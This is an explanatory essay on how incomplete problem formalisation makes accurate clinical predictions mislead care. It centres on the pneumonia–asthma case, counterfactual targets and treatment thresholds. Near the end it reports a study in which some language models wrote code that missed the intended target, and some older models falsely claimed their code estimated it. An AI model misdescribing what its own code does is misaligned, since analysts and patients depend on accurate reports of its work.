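# Incomplete problem formalisation in medical AI, and why a correct prediction may not solve the clinical problem

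## From a clinical problem to a prediction target

Clinical machine-learning systems learn from the records of past patients to make a prediction about a new one, such as the chance of dying within a month, the chance of having a disease or the cost of next year's care. Hospitals and insurers use these predictions to help decide whom to admit, test, treat or enrol in a programme. To build such a system, somebody must first turn a practical aim ("treat the people who need it") into something a computer can optimise, which means choosing a quantity to predict, data to learn it from and a measure of success. This translation is the *problem formalisation*. It is *incomplete* when it leaves out something the decision depends on, such as what the treatment would change, what the clinician already knows, who else needs the bed or what the patient wants.

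A model built on an incomplete formalisation of the clinical problem can pass every test its developers set and still lead to poor care, because the tests leave out the same things. A correct prediction then "only partially solves your original problem", as Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Importance of Interpretability* puts it.

### From the aim to the test score

In emergency triage, for example, staff decide which arriving patients a doctor should see first. They aim to find the people who would suffer most from waiting, but nobody records that quantity. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists choose what to predict, asked participants from healthcare to tackle this problem for an imagined model that identifies patients with high "medical acuity". It offered them five recorded outcomes for the model to predict: admission to hospital, a return to the emergency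 room within three days, death in hospital, a 12-hour length of stay, and admission to intensive care within 12 hours. Participants also saw how well a model predicted each outcome.

None of the five outcomes is the same as acuity. Admission to hospital records a doctor's decision, which may depend on how many beds were free that night. Death in hospital leaves out heart-attack patients saved by prompt treatment, even though they were among the most urgent cases. A return within three days identifies some people whom staff sent home too early but misses everyone who was too ill to go home. The outcome that a model predicts best may not be the one closest to the aim, but researchers could easily choose it anyway, because predictive performance is expressed as a number and closeness to the aim is not.

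The *prediction target* is the quantity that developers build a model to predict. A *label* is the recorded value that stands for the target in the data, and a *proxy* is a recorded quantity that developers use in place of an important one that nobody measured. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and closely related conditions) from electrocardiograms, describes a common problem with proxies. Access to care, use of care, measurement and treatment all affect what is recorded, so a model can predict the proxy accurately while learning a distorted version of the clinical quantity it stands for.

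Once the labels are fixed, training is mechanical. The model takes in a patient's features (age, blood results, past diagnoses) and outputs a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the *loss*, a formula for how far the outputs are from the labels. A standard loss depends only on the outputs and the labels, so it doesn't account for what a doctor will do with the number or whether errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other.

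Developers then test the model on patients held back from training, and they usually report two properties. *Discrimination* is how well the model ranks patients. It is commonly measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with the event scores above a random patient without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Since only the order counts, halving every predicted risk doesn't change the AUC. *Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. For example, about 20% of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk should have the event. A model that gives everyone the average risk passes this check but can't tell patients apart, so developers need both measures.

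Both of them compare outputs with labels, though, so neither can show a gap between the labels and the aim. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls equating accuracy with agreement between outputs and labels the "label-matching conception". His example is a tool that screens skin lesions for cancer, with biopsy results as labels. A clerk may enter a result wrongly, or the biopsy may miss a tumour, and better data collection can reduce both errors. Even if every biopsy result were correct, the data would still reflect who got a biopsy and when. Black patients in the United States are typically diagnosed at a later stage, so the data may include few early cases among them. The doctor wants to know what a timely and reliable diagnostic procedure would find in this patient, whether or not similar patients received one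 in the past.

*Target specification bias* is Tal's term for a mismatch between the target that decision makers have in mind and the target that the labels record. A better choice of label may fix a crude proxy, but this mismatch remains even when the label is a real diagnosis of the disease itself, because nobody can collect records of what would have happened under different care. Tal considers the objection that machine learning is only meant to reproduce associations in the actual world. He replies that even ideal labels are stand-ins for the target, and that someone has to justify the step from the labels to the target.

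### Outcomes with and without treatment

The care that might have gone differently is very often the treatment the doctor is now deciding about. T is 1 for a patient who received the treatment and 0 for one who did not, and Y is the recorded outcome, for instance 1 for death and 0 for survival. Y(1) is the outcome the patient would have with the treatment, and Y(0) is the outcome without it. These are *counterfactual outcomes*, meaning outcomes that would occur under a stated treatment, whether or not the patient received it. The record contains at most one of the two for any patient. The *treatment effect* is the difference between the expected values of Y(1) and Y(0).

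In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) explain how this affects prediction. Many decisions depend on E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention for a patient with features X. A model trained on all the records estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the decisions staff made in the past.

A hypothetical example shows how a correct prediction can differ from the risks a doctor needs to compare. In a group of patients with identical records, 40% would die without treatment and 10% would die with it. Doctors have treated two thirds of the group, chosen effectively at random, so the recorded death rate is 20% (two thirds of 10% plus one third of 40%). A model that predicts 20% is perfectly calibrated for new patients if treatment habits stay the same. But 20% is not the risk under either of the doctor's options, and it doesn't show the 30-percentage-point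 difference between them. If the hospital takes 20% to mean "fairly safe" and treats fewer of these patients, the death rate will rise towards 40%, and the prediction will become wrong because people acted on it.

One theoretical remedy is to fit the model only to untreated patients, which Zhang and Coston show estimates E[Y(0) | X] under certain assumptions. *Conditional ignorability* requires that, among patients with the same recorded features, whether a patient was treated is unrelated to how that patient would have fared without treatment. *Overlap* requires that some patients of every relevant kind went untreated. Similarly, a model fitted only to treated patients estimates E[Y(1) | X] under the corresponding assumptions. Ignorability is a strong assumption in medicine because doctors decide partly on what they see at the bedside. Much of this is never recorded, and its influence can't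 be measured from the database. Overlap fails where doctors make the same treatment decision for every patient of a given kind.

When missing outcomes cannot be recovered from other patients, researchers have tried asking experts to estimate them. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies forecasts for patients after cardiac arrest, where clinical decisions determine which outcomes are observed. The researchers used experts' guesses at the unobserved outcomes as labels. They acknowledge that these labels are imperfect, since a guess can be wrong and two experts can disagree about the same patient. They also warn that testing a model only on patients whose outcomes are certain may misrepresent how well it performs on the others.

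Large language models (LLMs) now write much analysis code, so how often developers notice the problem may depend partly on the code these models produce. Zhang and Coston asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write prediction code for several settings, including a care-management programme for patients with complex needs. The intended target there was the expected cost of a patient's care without enrolment. When the request gave only general background, none of the 180 responses from the six older models used a procedure that estimates this target, and 3 of the 150 from the five newer models did. When the request explained in plain language how enrolment affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, the share of responses that did so rose to 57% for the older models and 99% for the newer ones.

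I would not be fair to the language models to read this simply as failure, so two details of the set-up matter.

The bare request never named the target, so predicting recorded cost was a defensible reading. Only about 0.9% of the patients in the healthcare data had enrolled, so the two targets can hardly have differed much for the average patient. Still, the result shows which formalisation is the default. In 60 of the 150 newer responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. Analysts may not correct the default either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which expert analysts followed their LLM agent's randomly assigned preference in 86% of choices about outcome measures, comparison methods, populations and weighting.

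### Incompleteness and uncertainty

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) describe the idea that connects these gaps, which is incomplete problem formalisation. They argue that a machine-learning system needs to explain its outputs when the formalisation is incomplete. Software that sorts mail by postal code does not need to, in their view, because its mistakes do little harm or because long use has shown that it works.

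Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's location may be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Similarly, a small data set or a poor sensor makes a medical model's estimate vary more, and the developers can report by how much. Incompleteness, by contrast, produces what Doshi-Velez and Kim call "some kind of unquantified bias". In the invented group above, a hundred times more records would shrink the margin of error around 20% to almost nothing. The doctor would then have a precise figure for the wrong quantity, and the narrow margin would make it look more trustworthy.

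Doshi-Velez and Kim give five scenarios in which incompleteness arises. In scientific understanding, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can fully specify in a form that a computer could optimise. In safety, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system might fail, so tests cannot cover them all. In ethics, a notion such as fairness may be too abstract to encode, and developers may fail to anticipate a bias. With mismatched objectives, the algorithm optimises a stand-in for the ultimate goal. In multi-objective trade-offs, two well-defined aims compete, such as privacy and prediction quality, and people may have to balance them case by case.

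Their medical example of mismatched objectives is a clinical system that optimises cholesterol control without considering how likely patients are to take the drug. They give no figures, but suppose drug A lowers cholesterol by 50% in people who take it, and 40% of patients keep taking it. Drug B lowers it by 30%, and 80% keep taking it. A system that compares the drugs by their effect in people who take them will recommend A. If patients who stop get no benefit, the average reduction across everyone with a prescription is 20% for A and 24% for B. The system therefore recommends the worse drug even though its estimates of both drugs' effects are correct.

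The line between incompleteness and uncertainty is less fixed than the 2017 paper may suggest. Once someone thinks of adherence and measures it, the model can include it as another uncertain quantity. Tal describes a similar practice among physicists who work with atomic clocks. The definition of the second assumes a caesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory can provide, so they estimate how far each clock departs from that ideal and include the uncertainty of the estimate in the clock's total uncertainty. But someone has to notice an omission before anyone can quantify it, and error bars don't show what has been left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose explanations as one way to make such gaps visible, though other researchers dispute this.

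Lipton (2016) made a related argument a year earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. He observes that the usual test scores need only predictions and true labels, so people who also ask for an interpretation must want something those scores do not capture. For example, an employer using a hiring algorithm wants productive staff and ethical, lawful decisions, but can typically optimise only productivity directly. Lipton allows that richer loss functions and performance measures could narrow the gap for some problems, but he holds that when the formulation itself is flawed, "neither algorithms nor experiments are sufficient to address the underlying problem".

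Lipton's claim seems right about algorithms, because a stronger optimiser only gets closer to the stated target. It is too sweeping about experiments, unless Lipton means experiments that score predictions against labels. A trial that compares how patients fare with and without the system could show that a formulation is bad, even if it could not fix it.

Anastasio (2026), in *Beyond Algorithms*, makes the same point about medical imaging. With stronger optimisation, deep-learning methods that reconstruct scans can score excellently on pixel-by-pixel fidelity while suppressing the features that matter for diagnosis. He is less concerned about software that merely flags scans for a human to read sooner. The benchmark task is then close to the clinical decision, so a higher AUC can mean a faster workflow and, in some settings, perhaps better outcomes.

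### From a risk to a decision

Even if the target is right and the predicted risk is correct, the doctor still has to know whether a risk of, say, 15% is high enough to act on. That depends on *utility*, a number that expresses how good an outcome is for the person or body making the decision. Pauker and Kassirer derived this relationship in 1975, and *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their derivation.

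Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease, with no further test available. There are four possible results, each with its utility: U1 for treating a sick patient, U2 for treating a healthy one, U3 for leaving a sick patient untreated and U4 for leaving a healthy one untreated. The expected utility of each option weights these by their probabilities:

Treat: p × U1 + (1 − p) × U2

Do not treat: p × U3 + (1 − p) × U4

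Call B = U1 − U3 the benefit of treating a sick patient, and H = U4 − U2 the harm of treating a healthy one. B is a net figure, from which the side effects that sick patients suffer have already gone. Subtracting the second line from the first gives p × B − (1 − p) × H. Treatment is the better option when this is positive, which happens when

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the *decision threshold*, which depends only on the ratio of B to H. The more a sick patient would gain from treatment relative to what a healthy one would lose, the lower the probability at which treatment makes sense.

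Two hypothetical patients each have a correctly predicted risk of 15%. For one, B is nine times H, so the treatment threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and the doctor should treat. The expected gain is 0.15 × 9H − 0.85 × H, or 0.5H. The other patient is frailer, or minds the side effects more, so B is only three times H. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and the doctor should not treat, because treatment has an expected loss of 0.4H. No improvement to the model could show that these patients need opposite decisions, because its labels include neither B nor H.

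Pauker and Kassirer later added the option of ordering a test. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), they derived two thresholds from the test's reliability and risks and the treatment's benefits and risks. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat at once above the "test-treatment" threshold, and order the test only between the two.

The 1975 formula uses the probability that a disease is present. Many medical models instead predict an event that treatment is meant to prevent. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that applying the formula to these predictions can count the same harm twice, once in the probability and once in the utilities. For these cases they derive another threshold, which is the added risk of harm from treatment, multiplied by how bad the patient finds that harm relative to the event, and divided by the proportion of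 events that treatment prevents.

They apply it to rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, in patients who have already had one clot. In the trial they use, clots recurred in 7.1% of patients on placebo and 1.3% on the drug, a relative reduction of 81.2%. They put the added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. A patient who finds a bleed as bad as a clot should therefore take the drug if their risk of recurrence is above 0.048/0.812, or 5.9%. The threshold is 4.4% for a patient who finds a bleed three quarters as bad as a clot, which they report as the typical view, and 0.3% for patients who would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. So at a 5% risk of recurrence, the typical patient should take the drug, but a patient who finds the two events equally bad should not.

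This comparison requires the risk without treatment, which is the expected value of Y(0). A model will tend to understate that risk if many of the patients it was trained on took the drug. The two kinds of gap can therefore compound, because the doctor may compare the wrong risk with a threshold that ignores the patient's wishes.

The threshold is also an incomplete formalisation. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, a commentary on the 1975 paper, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions behind the threshold, including a single possible illness and a well-defined, effective treatment. They add that people have a poor grasp of probabilities and find utilities hard to measure, and that the method is more readily accepted for health programmes than for individual patients. However, even a rough ratio of benefit to harm provides information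 that an AUC lacks. A measure called net benefit uses that ratio to score a model's true and false alarms.

Seven such gaps have appeared in medicine. Labels may reflect how patients fared under the same care that the model is meant to help allocate. A proxy may track who receives services more closely than who needs them. A correct forecast of survival does not show whether a treatment would help. A correct warning may arrive when the clinician is already acting on the same suspicion. When patients compete for a scarce organ, the formula that ranks them includes a choice about whose benefit counts, and over how many years. Treatment advice may suit the disease without accounting for what the patient would give up to be rid of it. Finally, a correct answer does little good if the person who receives it does not then act correctly.

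## Pneumonia and asthma: predicting death under the care patients already received

In the mid-1990s, doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh set out to find pneumonia patients who could safely be treated at home. In 1987, pneumonia had led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States, at a cost of over $3 billion, according to *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997). Home treatment would be cheaper, and usually more comfortable for patients with mild cases. The researchers planned to predict each patient's probability of dying, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients.

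One program predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. That was true of the records, but a hospital that sent asthmatic patients home because of this prediction would have endangered them.

### The asthma rule

The main dataset covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia and discharged between July 1987 and December 1988. The label was death in hospital within 60 days, so a patient who went home and died the next day counted as a survivor. The researchers trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

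*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that the most accurate models were neural networks, which pass inputs through layers of adjustable weights that people can't easily interpret. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical model that gives each feature a single weight. On the 14,199 patients, their AUC advantage was only about 0.02.

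The project also tested a program that learned if–then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict high risk". It was less accurate than the neural networks, but anyone could read its rules. On one of the pneumonia datasets, it learned that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general.

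The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They could have corrected it, but they decided not to use the networks on patients because they feared there were other such patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it. The episode has become a standard argument for interpretable models.

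The intensive-care explanation is less certain than the 2015 account implies. In the conference talk *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the doctors thought asthmatic patients were "probably" admitted at once, "or possibly even" to intensive care. They also suspected that people with asthma notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier. If early arrival explains part of the lower death rate, that part of the advantage might remain when the patient is treated at home.

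The lower death rate among asthmatic patients may have another cause, because the dataset contained only inpatients. Suppose doctors admitted almost everyone with asthma but sent other people with mild pneumonia home. The asthmatic inpatients would be less ill on average than the other inpatients, even if intensive care did nothing for them. The recorded features would account for some of that difference, but perhaps not all of it. Neither of Caruana's accounts separates these causes, so the records alone could not establish that asthmatic patients would do worse at home, and that belief depends on what doctors know about asthma.

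### What the researchers already knew

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had thought about the gap between the data and the decision. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995) describes their rule-learning work, which accounted for the unequal harm of different errors, a factor that is often omitted. Sending home a patient who then dies is much worse than admitting one who would have recovered anyway, so they specified how many times worse the program should treat the first error, and tried ratios from 1 to 80.

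The project's clinicians wanted about 99% of the patients labelled "low risk" to survive. When both kinds of error counted equally, the program classified 89.9% of the test patients correctly, but only by labelling nearly everyone low risk, and almost a tenth of those patients died. When labelling a patient who died as low risk counted 30 times as much as the opposite error, the program classified just 44.6% correctly. However, 15 of the 1,521 patients it labelled low risk died, which met the clinicians' requirement.

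Even so, every death in this calculation occurred in hospital. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledge that any model learned from these data assumes that hospital patients with a very low death rate would not die more often as outpatients. For this reason, they named their two classes "low risk" and "high risk" rather than "outpatient" and "admit". They planned to check the assumption in a separate study that included outpatients. The assumption is hardest to believe for patients with asthma.

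Cooper and colleagues, who compared eight methods on the same patients, were similarly cautious. They called for careful validation, preferably through randomised trials, and noted that a doctor would also have to consider the time to recovery, whether family could help at home and what the patient preferred. The methods' error rates differed by less than one percentage point over the range they examined, so on these patients the project lost little accuracy by giving up the neural networks. The inputs were the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some may not have been available when a doctor had to decide on admission.

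The assumption about outpatients matters beyond this project. In *A Prediction Rule to Identify Low-Risk Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*, Fine, Auble and colleagues (1997) derived the Pneumonia Severity Index, a rule with five risk classes, from 14,199 adult inpatients, apparently the same patients used in this project. The index assigns patients in the two lowest risk classes to home treatment. Two American medical societies prefer it for judging who needs hospital admission, according to *Hospital Admission Patterns in Adult Patients with Community-Acquired Pneumonia*.

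A score built from inpatients may still be safe for most people, but checking this requires following the patients who go home. Jones, Jones and colleagues (2014) did this for their own admission criteria in *Validating hospital admission criteria for decision support in pneumonia*. They counted how many patients sent home by seven emergency departments in Utah were admitted to hospital within 7 days or died within 30 days.

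### The 2015 reanalysis

Two decades after the original project, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with the same division into training and test sets. Each patient had 46 features, from age and heart rate to laboratory results and chest X-ray findings, and 1,542 patients (10.86%) had died. They fitted a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which has this form:

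log-odds of death = baseline + f1(age) + f2(asthma) + … + g1(age, cancer) + …

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and adding 1 to the log-odds more than doubles the odds. Each f is a curve or step that the algorithm learns from the data, and each g covers a pair of features. Because the model adds these terms up, a doctor can see each term's contribution on a graph. Logistic regression is the special case in which every f is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

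The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, the highest of the methods Caruana and colleagues compared. Logistic regression reached 0.843, and two methods that combine many decision trees reached 0.846 and 0.849. They say these differences are not huge. More interestingly, the asthma term again lowered the predicted risk. An expert could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend further investigation before anyone edits the model's terms for these conditions. Past care also seems to have affected the inputs as well as the outcomes. The database recorded a missing blood urea nitrogen result as zero, and the model assigned a lower risk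 to patients with a zero, probably because doctors hadn't ordered the test for people who looked well.

The test set could not have revealed any of this, because its patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care. The asthma pattern therefore held there too, and a model with a corrected asthma term should, if anything, score slightly worse on it.

### A correct prediction for the wrong decision

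An example with invented numbers shows how the prediction could be correct but misused. The example compares two groups of pneumonia patients whose records are identical except for asthma. The treatment is intensive care, and the outcome is death.

| Group | Received intensive care | Would die with it | Would die without it | Recorded death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 90% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
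| No asthma | 10% | 2% | 12% | 11% |

The recorded rate is the average of the two death rates, weighted by how many patients received each kind of care. For the asthma group it is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25%, or 7%. This is E[Y | X], and a model that predicts 7% for these patients and 11% for the others is perfectly calibrated. But when patients arrive at the hospital, clinicians need to know their risk of death without intensive care, E[Y(0) | X]. This is 25% for the asthma group and 12% for the others, so the group with the lower recorded rate has the higher risk.

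If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 10%, it will admit the patients without asthma and turn away those with it. If home treatment is no better than a ward without intensive care, this policy will raise deaths among asthmatic patients from 70 to about 250 per 1,000, even though the model's predictions were correct for the care patients received in the past.

The number that misleads the hospital could be exactly what an insurer needs. In Caruana's example, the insurer has to know how many patients will survive so that it can set prices and reserve money for their care. Asthmatic patients will keep receiving intensive treatment whatever the insurer predicts, so 7% is the correct figure for its accounts. Caruana concludes that whether the model is right depends on what people use it for.

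### Why the repairs fall short

The quickest repair is to set the asthma term to zero. The model then ignores asthma instead of treating it as protective, and gives patients with and without asthma the same prediction. If one patient in ten has asthma, that prediction is about 10.5%, less than half of the true 25% risk that asthma patients would face without intensive care. An expert could redraw the term to make the prediction 25%, but would need to know that figure already, because the fitted model doesn't provide it.

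Retraining without the asthma feature may be no better. Patients with asthma are more likely to wheeze, for example, so the new model could attribute part of the lower risk to wheezing, which would be harder to spot. Caruana and colleagues mention removing the feature as one possible repair, but Caruana said in a 2017 talk that removing such variables can't solve the problem. The later view seems right to me, because the labels still reflect the effect of past care whichever features the developers remove.

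Caruana and colleagues list two other options. Developers could leave asthmatic patients out of the training data, and the model would then score them as if they had no asthma. Or developers could record every asthmatic patient as having died, which would push their predicted risk of death towards 100% and keep them in hospital. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that this would confuse needing care with dying. A written rule to admit everyone with asthma would also keep these patients in hospital, without corrupting the data. The rule would be a sensible precaution, but it would protect only groups that somebody has already identified.

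A more principled approach is to train the model only on patients who did not receive intensive care. This estimates E[Y(0) | X] under conditional ignorability and overlap, the two assumptions introduced earlier. In the invented example, 100 of every 1,000 asthmatic patients went without intensive care and 25 of them died, so the model would learn the correct 25%. But doctors don't withhold intensive care at random. Ignorability would fail if they withheld it from the 100 patients who looked least ill. Perhaps only 8 of those patients would have died, and the model would learn 8%.

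Overlap fails when doctors treat nearly everyone. If just 2 of the 1,000 asthmatic patients had gone without intensive care, the observed death rate among those two could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Inverse-propensity weighting would use them to represent all 1,000 by dividing each one's weight by the probability that a patient of that kind went untreated, so each would count as 500 people. If no asthmatic patients had gone untreated, there would be nothing to weight. A model could still produce an estimate from patients without asthma, which here would be about 12%. That estimate would look no different from the model's other predictions, even though no patient with asthma had contributed to it.

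The overlap problem was worse in the real dataset than in the example. For the admission decision, Y(0) must mean the outcome at home. Nobody in the data had stayed at home, so overlap failed for every patient. Follow-up data like those of Jones and colleagues supply some of the missing outcomes, but only for the kinds of patients whom doctors were willing to send home. A randomised trial could supply more, but few doctors would agree to send asthmatic patients home at random if they believed this would kill some of them.

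### How far the comparison with measurement reaches

Tal uses the pneumonia project to illustrate target specification bias. He sees no reason to think that anyone miscounted the deaths, so the labels appeared accurate. In his view, though, the doctors wanted to know each patient's risk of death "all other things being equal", if every patient had received the same quality of care. He compares the gap between that risk and the risk under the care patients actually received to a systematic error in a measuring instrument. Repeating a measurement with a biased instrument doesn't reveal the bias, and collecting more records from the same hospitals would not have revealed this one, because the hospitals would have kept treating asthmatic patients the same way.

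He looks for a remedy in metrology, the science of measurement, and in the way physicists correct their atomic clocks. Caesium atoms disturb one another, for example, so physicists run a clock at several densities of caesium and use theory and statistics to work out how fast it would tick at zero density. When they calibrate a less accurate clock against it, they also carry over the estimated biases, so that they don't judge the second clock only by how well it copies the first.

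Tal wants developers of medical models to do something similar. Developers and doctors would first state what has to stay equal in the imagined scenario, then form and test hypotheses about how actual care differed from it. Interpretable models and causal inference can help, but clinicians still have to judge which scenario is relevant. The developers would then report accuracy against the target as the doctors define it, with a margin of uncertainty. Tal admits that such reporting is at an early stage in machine learning, and that patients, doctors and insurers may define the same target differently.

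This is a convincing criticism of how developers report accuracy, but the remedy is less convincing in the case he uses to motivate it. Physicists can estimate how a clock would behave at zero density because they are free to vary the density. To make a similar estimate, a hospital would have to vary the care of people with asthma, which it cannot do as freely.

In the invented example, 100 of 1,000 asthmatic patients went without intensive care, and 25 of those 100 died. Nobody knows how many of the other 900 would have died without it. It could be none or all of them, so the risk of death without intensive care for the whole group is between 2.5% and 92.5%.

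Medical knowledge can narrow this range, as Tal would expect. If intensive care never kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, then the 45 who died despite receiving it would also have died without it. The lowest possible figure then rises to 70 in 1,000, or 7%, which is also the model's prediction. Under this assumption, the figure that made asthmatic patients look safe is the lowest their risk without intensive care could be. The range still runs from 7% to 92.5%, and narrowing it further requires assumptions that can't be tested with these records.

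"The same quality of care" also needs to specify which care. In the example, asthmatic patients have a 5% risk of death if everyone receives intensive care and a 25% risk if nobody does. Care is equal in both cases, and a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs both figures. Tal allows for this when he says that doctors may want several counterfactual predictions, one for each treatment.

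He also argues that moving asthmatic patients up the list would make the model both fairer and more accurate, contrary to the common view that developers must trade one for the other. I agree, given how he defines accuracy. But nobody could demonstrate the gain in accuracy with the pneumonia data, because the test set contains no outcomes from the imagined scenario.

### Whether language models catch the problem

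The Pittsburgh researchers recognised the problem with their data because they thought about where the records came from. Much of this work may now fall to large language models, and Zhang and Coston tested whether those models choose the right target when they write the analysis. Their study, which produced the healthcare results described earlier, also covered child welfare and job training. In each setting, staff had given some people an intervention that could change the recorded outcome, and the intended target was the outcome without that intervention.

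Each request described the task and the dataset's columns, showed ten example rows and asked for Python code. Zhang and Coston used seven versions of the request. The first gave no guidance about the target. Three explained in plain language how the intervention affects outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, with varying detail about the target. A fifth stated the target in formal notation and told the model to assume conditional ignorability. A sixth told the model to train only on untreated cases and explained why, and the last combined the formal target, the assumption and the procedure. For each dataset, they sent every version 30 times to each of 11 models, which produced 9,240 responses in total.

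With the full specification, 99–100% of the code estimated the intended target, in every setting and for both sets of models. Without guidance, the rates were lower and varied a good deal between settings:

| Setting, no guidance | Six older models | Five newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0% | 2% |
| Child welfare | 0% | 23% |
| Job training | 20% | 78% |

Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on job training because that dataset is famous in causal inference research, which discusses this problem. If so, some of their success comes from familiarity with the example and may not carry over to a hospital's own records. The healthcare data also came from a well-known study, but that study is known for a different problem, the use of cost as a label. About a quarter of the newer models' healthcare responses, across all versions of the request, named the study or related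 work.

The text accompanying the code did not always match what the code did. Of the 60 unguided healthcare responses in which newer models mentioned the problem without fixing it, 25 included a warning that the code did not estimate the outcome without the intervention. The mismatch was more worrying in older models' responses when the request included a plain-language explanation. About 8% of these responses across the three settings contained misleading claims, nearly all of them that the code estimated the intended target when it did not. The figure for newer models was about 0.15%.

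Zhang and Coston did not run the code. A language model from Anthropic scored the responses, and one of the researchers checked samples of the scores. The model and the researcher agreed on whether the code estimated the right target in 104 of 105 cases in the main sample for the newer models, so that scoring is probably sound. The healthcare and child-welfare records were synthetic, and Zhang and Coston did not study how analysts would use the responses.

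The pneumonia case suggests a further reason for caution about the 99–100%. Zhang and Coston's scoring counts code as correct if it trains only on untreated patients, though they stress that this gives the right answer only if the assumptions hold. When told to use this procedure, the models did so in every healthcare response, but only 3% of the older models' responses and 11% of the newer models' named any assumption behind it. The same code applied to the Pittsburgh patients would be scored as correct, even though it would estimate asthmatic patients' risk from almost no patients with asthma. A few more lines of code to count the untreated patients in each group would reveal the missing overlap, but such a count can't test ignorability.

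## Whether explanations reveal what the formalisation left out

The Pittsburgh researchers found the asthma problem by reading a rule. This suggests a general remedy for incomplete formalisations. If nobody can write the missing part into the objective, a person should still be able to find the gap by inspecting the model's reasoning. Doshi-Velez and Kim defend interpretability for this reason, and define it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand. An explanation might show, for instance, that a model relies on a relationship that cannot be causal.

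Explanations work as a remedy only if they describe what the model really does. The reader also has to find something suspicious in the explanation, work out what is wrong, and act on it.

### What the asthma rule supports

In the Pittsburgh case, the rule was short, its readers knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they were deciding whether to use a model at all, with no patient waiting. The case shows that a readable model can expose an error that a test set doesn't reveal. But it is a single case, and people retell it because the error was found, so it can't show how often this happens. The same researchers missed similar patterns for chronic lung disease and chest pain, which emerged only in the 2015 reanalysis.

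Readers tend to notice a pattern only when it contradicts something they know. If doctors had treated very old pneumonia patients less aggressively than younger ones, a model trained on those records would overstate how many of the oldest patients would die with full treatment. Readers would probably miss the error, because the model's graph would show risk rising steeply with age, as any doctor would expect. Yet the error has the same source as the asthma rule.

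A doctor at the bedside is also worse placed than a researcher reviewing a model to notice what the formalisation left out. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish *global* interpretability (knowing which patterns a model contains) from *local* interpretability (knowing the reasons for one decision), and suggest that global interpretability matters for detecting bias. The asthma rule was a global pattern, but a ward doctor usually gets a local explanation and has little time to read it.

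People may not check a formula even when it is easy to check. *Stop comparing spells* (Mangalam and Kiyono, 2026) gives the example of the QT interval, a part of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram that shortens as the heart speeds up, so doctors correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides the interval by the square root of the time between beats, and it overcorrects when the heart is fast. Fridericia's formula uses the cube root instead. At 100 beats a minute, a measured interval of 360 milliseconds becomes about 465 with Bazett's formula and 427 with Fridericia's, a difference large enough that it can affect whether a doctor calls the interval prolonged. Mangalam and Kiyono want medical methods to be readable, but they observe that clinicians may not know which formula their machine uses. They also point out that a fully readable model can rely on spurious predictors.

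### London's case for validated accuracy

The philosopher Alex John London replied in 2019 that critics of opaque models expect explanations that medicine often does without. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium, a mood stabiliser, is still uncertain. Evidence of benefit justified the use of both drugs. Plausible explanations have also sometimes led to harmful treatment. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because theory held that removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but a series of trials eventually showed that the theory was false.

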